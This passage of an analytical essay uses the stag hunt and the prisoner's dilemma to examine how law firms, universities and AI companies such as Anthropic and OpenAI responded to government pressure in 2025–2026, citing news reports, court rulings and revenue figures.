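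A threatened firm could also collapse because its own partners left. Scheiber (2025), in *Why Big Law Firms Aren't Standing Together Against Trump's Assault*, describes how firms that used to promote their own lawyers came to lure each other's highest earners, who can take clients with them. Partners who expect others to leave have reason to leave first. The law professor John Morley compares this to a bank run, which McAdams classed as a stag hunt. A threatened firm therefore had one problem with its rivals and another among its partners. Rapoport, in *Scrappy or Strategic*, analyses both and concludes that Paul Weiss's settlement was predictable and that later settlers considered a united front a "pipe dream".

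Lawyers who arrange mergers are especially likely to change firms. Among the 100 highest-grossing firms, about 5,700 partners who do such deals had moved since 2018, compared with about 2,600 litigators. Merger clients also need federal approval for their deals. Scheiber notes that firms relying on this work generally settled, while Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey rely more on litigation. The firms that sued probably had less to lose by refusing, so their success does not prove that the others could have done the same.

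Some firms might have worried that a joint refusal would be illegal, since agreements among competitors can break antitrust law. Amar and Mazzone (2025), in *Why Coordinated Resistance by Law Firms*, argue that the First Amendment would have protected it. In 1961, the Supreme Court held that railroads could campaign together for rules that would hurt the trucking industry, because they were seeking government action. In 1963, it treated lawsuits as a way of petitioning the government. In 1982, it protected black citizens in Mississippi who had boycotted white merchants to win political change. Amar and Mazzone add that firms would have a weaker legal defense if they agreed to shun an AI tool that reduced the hours they could bill.

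The protection has limits. In 1990, the Supreme Court held that lawyers in Washington, D.C., had broken antitrust law by jointly refusing court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. The firms would have been defending their constitutional rights rather than seeking higher pay. But an agreement not to solicit each other's clients would still have been harder to defend than a joint lawsuit, and Paul Weiss needed rivals to leave its clients alone.

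Two proposals aim to discourage future settlements. Former federal judge Shira Scheindlin belongs to a group asking lawyers to sign a pledge against such deals. The law professor Seth Endo argues in *Law Firms Can Use Conduct Rule to Push Back on Trump Sanctions* (2026) that the settlements broke an existing rule against lawyers claiming to have improper influence over officials. If disciplinary authorities agreed, the rule would work like a ban on paying extortionists.

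### How the law firms fared

Strom (2026) reports in *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later* that Trump had not targeted another law firm since the judges ruled. The four firms that sued instead of settling may therefore have protected the rest of the profession, including the firms that settled. Endo cautions that the rulings bind the government only in its dealings with those four. A partner at a firm that settled was asked whether its deal protected it from future orders and answered, "nothing protects me".

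The Justice Department appealed all four rulings. It moved to drop the appeals on 2 March 2026, then reversed course the next day. In *Big Law Firms Who Surrendered to Trump's Demands Ended up Losing* (2026), the civil rights lawyer John Relman suggests that the department kept the appeals going because the nine deals would lose their force if the rulings stood. At the hearing on 14 May, the department argued that courts cannot review a president's decision to revoke a security clearance. According to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*, it said this would be true even if the president revoked the clearance over a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe.

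Settling did not visibly reduce the firms' income. The table uses figures from Above the Law's *The 2026 Am Law 100 Is Out, And Surprise* (2026) for some of the firms with the highest revenue per lawyer.

| Firm | Response | Growth in revenue per lawyer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn Emanuel | Neither settled nor sued | 23.4% |
| Susman Godfrey | Sued | 20.4% |
| Skadden | Settled | 12.1% |
| Kirkland & Ellis | Settled | 10.8% |
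| Paul Weiss | Settled | 10.0% |
| Cravath | Neither settled nor sued | 0.0% |
| All of the top 100 | | 8.7% |

Revenue rose at 94 of the top 100 firms that year. Jenner & Block (2026) also reported double-digit growth while it was fighting the government, but its leaders attributed the growth to larger client relationships. Six clients had each paid it more than $20 million in a year, compared with one a few years earlier.

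More than 260 lawyers left Paul Weiss in the year after its deal, 70 per cent more than in the year before, Strom reports. Some clients moved too. According to the ABA Journal, Microsoft replaced Simpson Thacher, which had settled, with Jenner & Block in a case about its purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard.

The firms that settled also found that the government could make new demands of them. The American Bar Association had sued over the attacks on law firms, and its lawyers were seeking the records of Boris Epshteyn, the president's personal lawyer, who had negotiated the deals. In July 2026, the Justice Department subpoenaed all nine firms that had settled, and the four that had sued, for similar records. *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that some of the firms that settled feared an executive order if they resisted.

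Some of the harm has fallen on people who need free lawyers. A Reuters investigation, which Thomas and Scarcella summarise, found that dozens of major firms had cut back free work and cases that might bring them into conflict with Trump. Smaller firms, which are less afraid of retribution, have taken on many of the cases against the administration.

### Which game the law firms were in

Adam Smith, Esq., a consultancy for law firms, compares the firms' position to the prisoner's dilemma and says that self-interest dictated giving in. This cannot be true of every firm, because four refused while others were settling, and those four did well.

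Whether firms that depend on mergers faced a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what one of them would have done if it had known that all the others would refuse. Karp's email suggests that Paul Weiss would have fought if it had had support, which would make this a stag hunt. But he was writing to colleagues who were upset about the deal, so he had reason to stress how little help the firm had received. If every other firm had refused, clients waiting for the government to approve a merger might have paid well for the one firm on good terms with the president. That temptation would make the game a prisoner's dilemma, and a united front would have needed penalties for firms that gave in, as well as trust.

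The revenues of the firms that settled do not show that they ended up worse off than if all the firms had refused. Partners who wanted to choose their cases without government pressure lost something. Partners who cared only about income may have lost nothing, like the Chinese officials whose competition mainly harmed the peasants.

Nobody can know what would have changed if the firms had resisted together. A judge had blocked much of the order against Perkins Coie eight days before Paul Weiss settled, so doubt about the law was probably not the main obstacle to resisting. The firms needed their clients to stay, and a hundred firms acting together might have achieved that where a court could not.

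### Universities and their research money

The Trump administration pressured universities by withholding research funds. In March 2025, it cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts with Columbia University, saying the university had failed to protect Jewish students from harassment. Columbia accepted most of the government's demands on 21 March. In July, it agreed to pay $221 million to settle the government's claims and recover most of its funding.

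Relman thinks universities might have held firm if the law firms had done so first, but the dates do not support this for Columbia. The government cancelled Columbia's funding on 7 March, almost two weeks before Paul Weiss settled, and Columbia gave in the day after Paul Weiss did.

Harvard's experience shows how much a university could lose by refusing alone. On 14 April 2025, it rejected government demands that included changes to hiring and admissions and an outside audit of the range of opinion on campus. Within hours, the government froze $2.2 billion in grants. Harvard sued, and in September a federal judge ruled that the government had acted illegally, in part by retaliating against protected speech. The government appealed. In April 2026, Relman described Harvard as the only threatened elite university to have fought back in court, and said it was winning.

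Faculty groups and unions, rather than the university's leaders, sued when the government demanded more than $1 billion from the University of California, Los Angeles. In November 2025, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government from using funding cuts to force a payment.

Universities also tried to organise. In spring 2025, the Rutgers university senate proposed that members of the Big Ten, a group of large universities, pool money and lawyers to defend any member under attack. Several other faculty senates backed the idea, but they could not commit their universities' money.

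Universities kept settling after Harvard's victory. Cornell agreed in November 2025 to pay $30 million to the government and spend another $30 million on agricultural research, and Northwestern agreed to pay $75 million. The government was withholding hundreds of millions of dollars from each. A lawsuit might take months to win, the government could then appeal, and the withheld money would not be available for research in the meantime.

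### The compact of October 2025

On 1 October 2025, the administration offered nine universities the Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education. Those that signed would get preference for some federal funding. In return they would, among other things, freeze tuition fees for five years, limit foreign students to 15 per cent of undergraduates and stop considering race or sex in admissions.

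| Date in October 2025 | Universities that declined |
|---|---|
| 10 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |
| 15 | Brown |
| 16 | Pennsylvania, Southern California |
| 17 | Virginia |
| 18 | Dartmouth |
| 20 | Arizona |

The other two, Vanderbilt and the University of Texas at Austin, neither signed nor refused outright that month.

Early refusals may have made later ones easier. For five days MIT was the only university to have declined, and then six more did so in less than a week. But the government had asked for comments by 20 October, so the answers would probably have come close together anyway. Harvard had also won its case a month earlier, which may have encouraged all nine.

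A university could refuse the compact, which was offered to nine, and still give in to a threat against itself alone, much like the defendants on a prosecutor's list. Virginia declined the compact on 17 October and five days later signed an agreement to end federal investigations. Brown declined it in October, having paid for a settlement in July. Cornell and Northwestern settled after seven universities had publicly refused the compact.

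The compact was a contest for favour, because a preference is worth less to each university the more universities have it. But signing required large, definite sacrifices in return for a vague advantage. If the universities thought the sacrifices outweighed the advantage, refusing was best for each of them regardless of what the others did, and there was no dilemma. MIT's refusal could still have helped any university that feared punishment for being the first to refuse.

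The frozen grants are closer to a prisoner's dilemma. A university that pays gets its money back whether or not others pay, and each settlement shows the government that its method works. To be sure this was a dilemma, we would need to know that the government would have demanded less of later universities if earlier ones had refused. Harvard did refuse, and the government went on to press others. One refusal may not have been enough to discourage it, or the government may have had political reasons to continue even when it was losing.

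### The Pentagon and the AI companies

In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's AI model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk if it did not give in.

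According to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, the government had previously applied this label only to foreign companies, to protect military systems from sabotage. A company that refused alone could therefore lose its contract, its reputation and some of its business with defence contractors, and another company that agreed could take its place.

Elon Musk's xAI agreed first. While the Pentagon was still negotiating with Google and OpenAI, employees of both companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to refuse. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* quotes the next line: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

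The letter had just over 200 signatures on the day of that report and nearly 900 by March. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Anthropic's talks then collapsed, and within hours OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon.

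The two companies disagree about what OpenAI gave up. Nolan writes that OpenAI seemed to have accepted terms that Anthropic had rejected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Altman, apparently in reply, said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

The letter describes a stag hunt, but OpenAI signed after its own position and Anthropic's were public. If OpenAI gave up the two limits, knowing where the others stood was not enough to keep it from submitting, as we would expect in a prisoner's dilemma. If its agreement preserved the limits in another form, OpenAI did not submit, and the Pentagon gave it roughly what it had refused Anthropic.

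The letter also came too late for all the companies to refuse, because xAI had already agreed. The employees who signed it could not commit their employers. A refusal by most of the companies may achieve little if the Pentagon needs only one capable supplier. In 2018, Google declined to renew a contract to analyse drone surveillance images, partly because its employees objected, and Amazon and Microsoft took over the work.

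### The government's case and the courts

The government argued that it could not trust Anthropic. In court in May 2026, its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, cited a "very real prospect of new red lines" and said the Pentagon had needed to act quickly. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) also reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government can simply stop buying from a supplier it does not trust.

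One could also argue that an elected government, rather than its suppliers, should decide how the military uses technology within the law. On that view, a joint refusal by AI companies would resemble a cartel. Someone who thinks the law permits too much surveillance would welcome the same refusal, and the companies' payoffs cannot show which view is right.

The courts have disagreed so far. On 26 March, Judge Lin, who had also ruled in the California universities case, blocked the wider government ban on Anthropic. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court nevertheless thought the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm. MeriTalk explained that, for the time being, Anthropic could not get Pentagon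 contracts but could work for other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

At a hearing in May, two of the three appeal judges seemed sceptical of Anthropic's case. In late August, Lin ruled that the designation before her was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she said the Pentagon's continued pursuit of work with the company did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". Observers expected the government to appeal, and the Washington case was still open.

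Anthropic got support from employees of rival companies, whereas Paul Weiss had hoped for public support from its rivals and got none. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief on Anthropic's side. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. But these employees were acting for themselves, and their companies went on competing for the Pentagon's business.

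The three AI companies that made a clear choice may have been in different positions. If OpenAI wanted the same limits as Anthropic, it could have been in a prisoner's dilemma. It could win valuable work by agreeing when others refused. If others agreed, it would lose the work by refusing and still not prevent the uses it objected to. But if every company had refused, the Pentagon might have had to accept the limits. There is no sign that xAI wanted the limits, and if it did not, joint refusal would have left it no better off.

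Submission was not a dominant strategy for Anthropic, because it refused after xAI had agreed and while two other rivals were still negotiating. It may have refused on principle, out of concern for its reputation among customers and staff, or because it was confident that it would win in court. Each of these reasons would change its payoffs differently, and we cannot tell from one decision which of them mattered.
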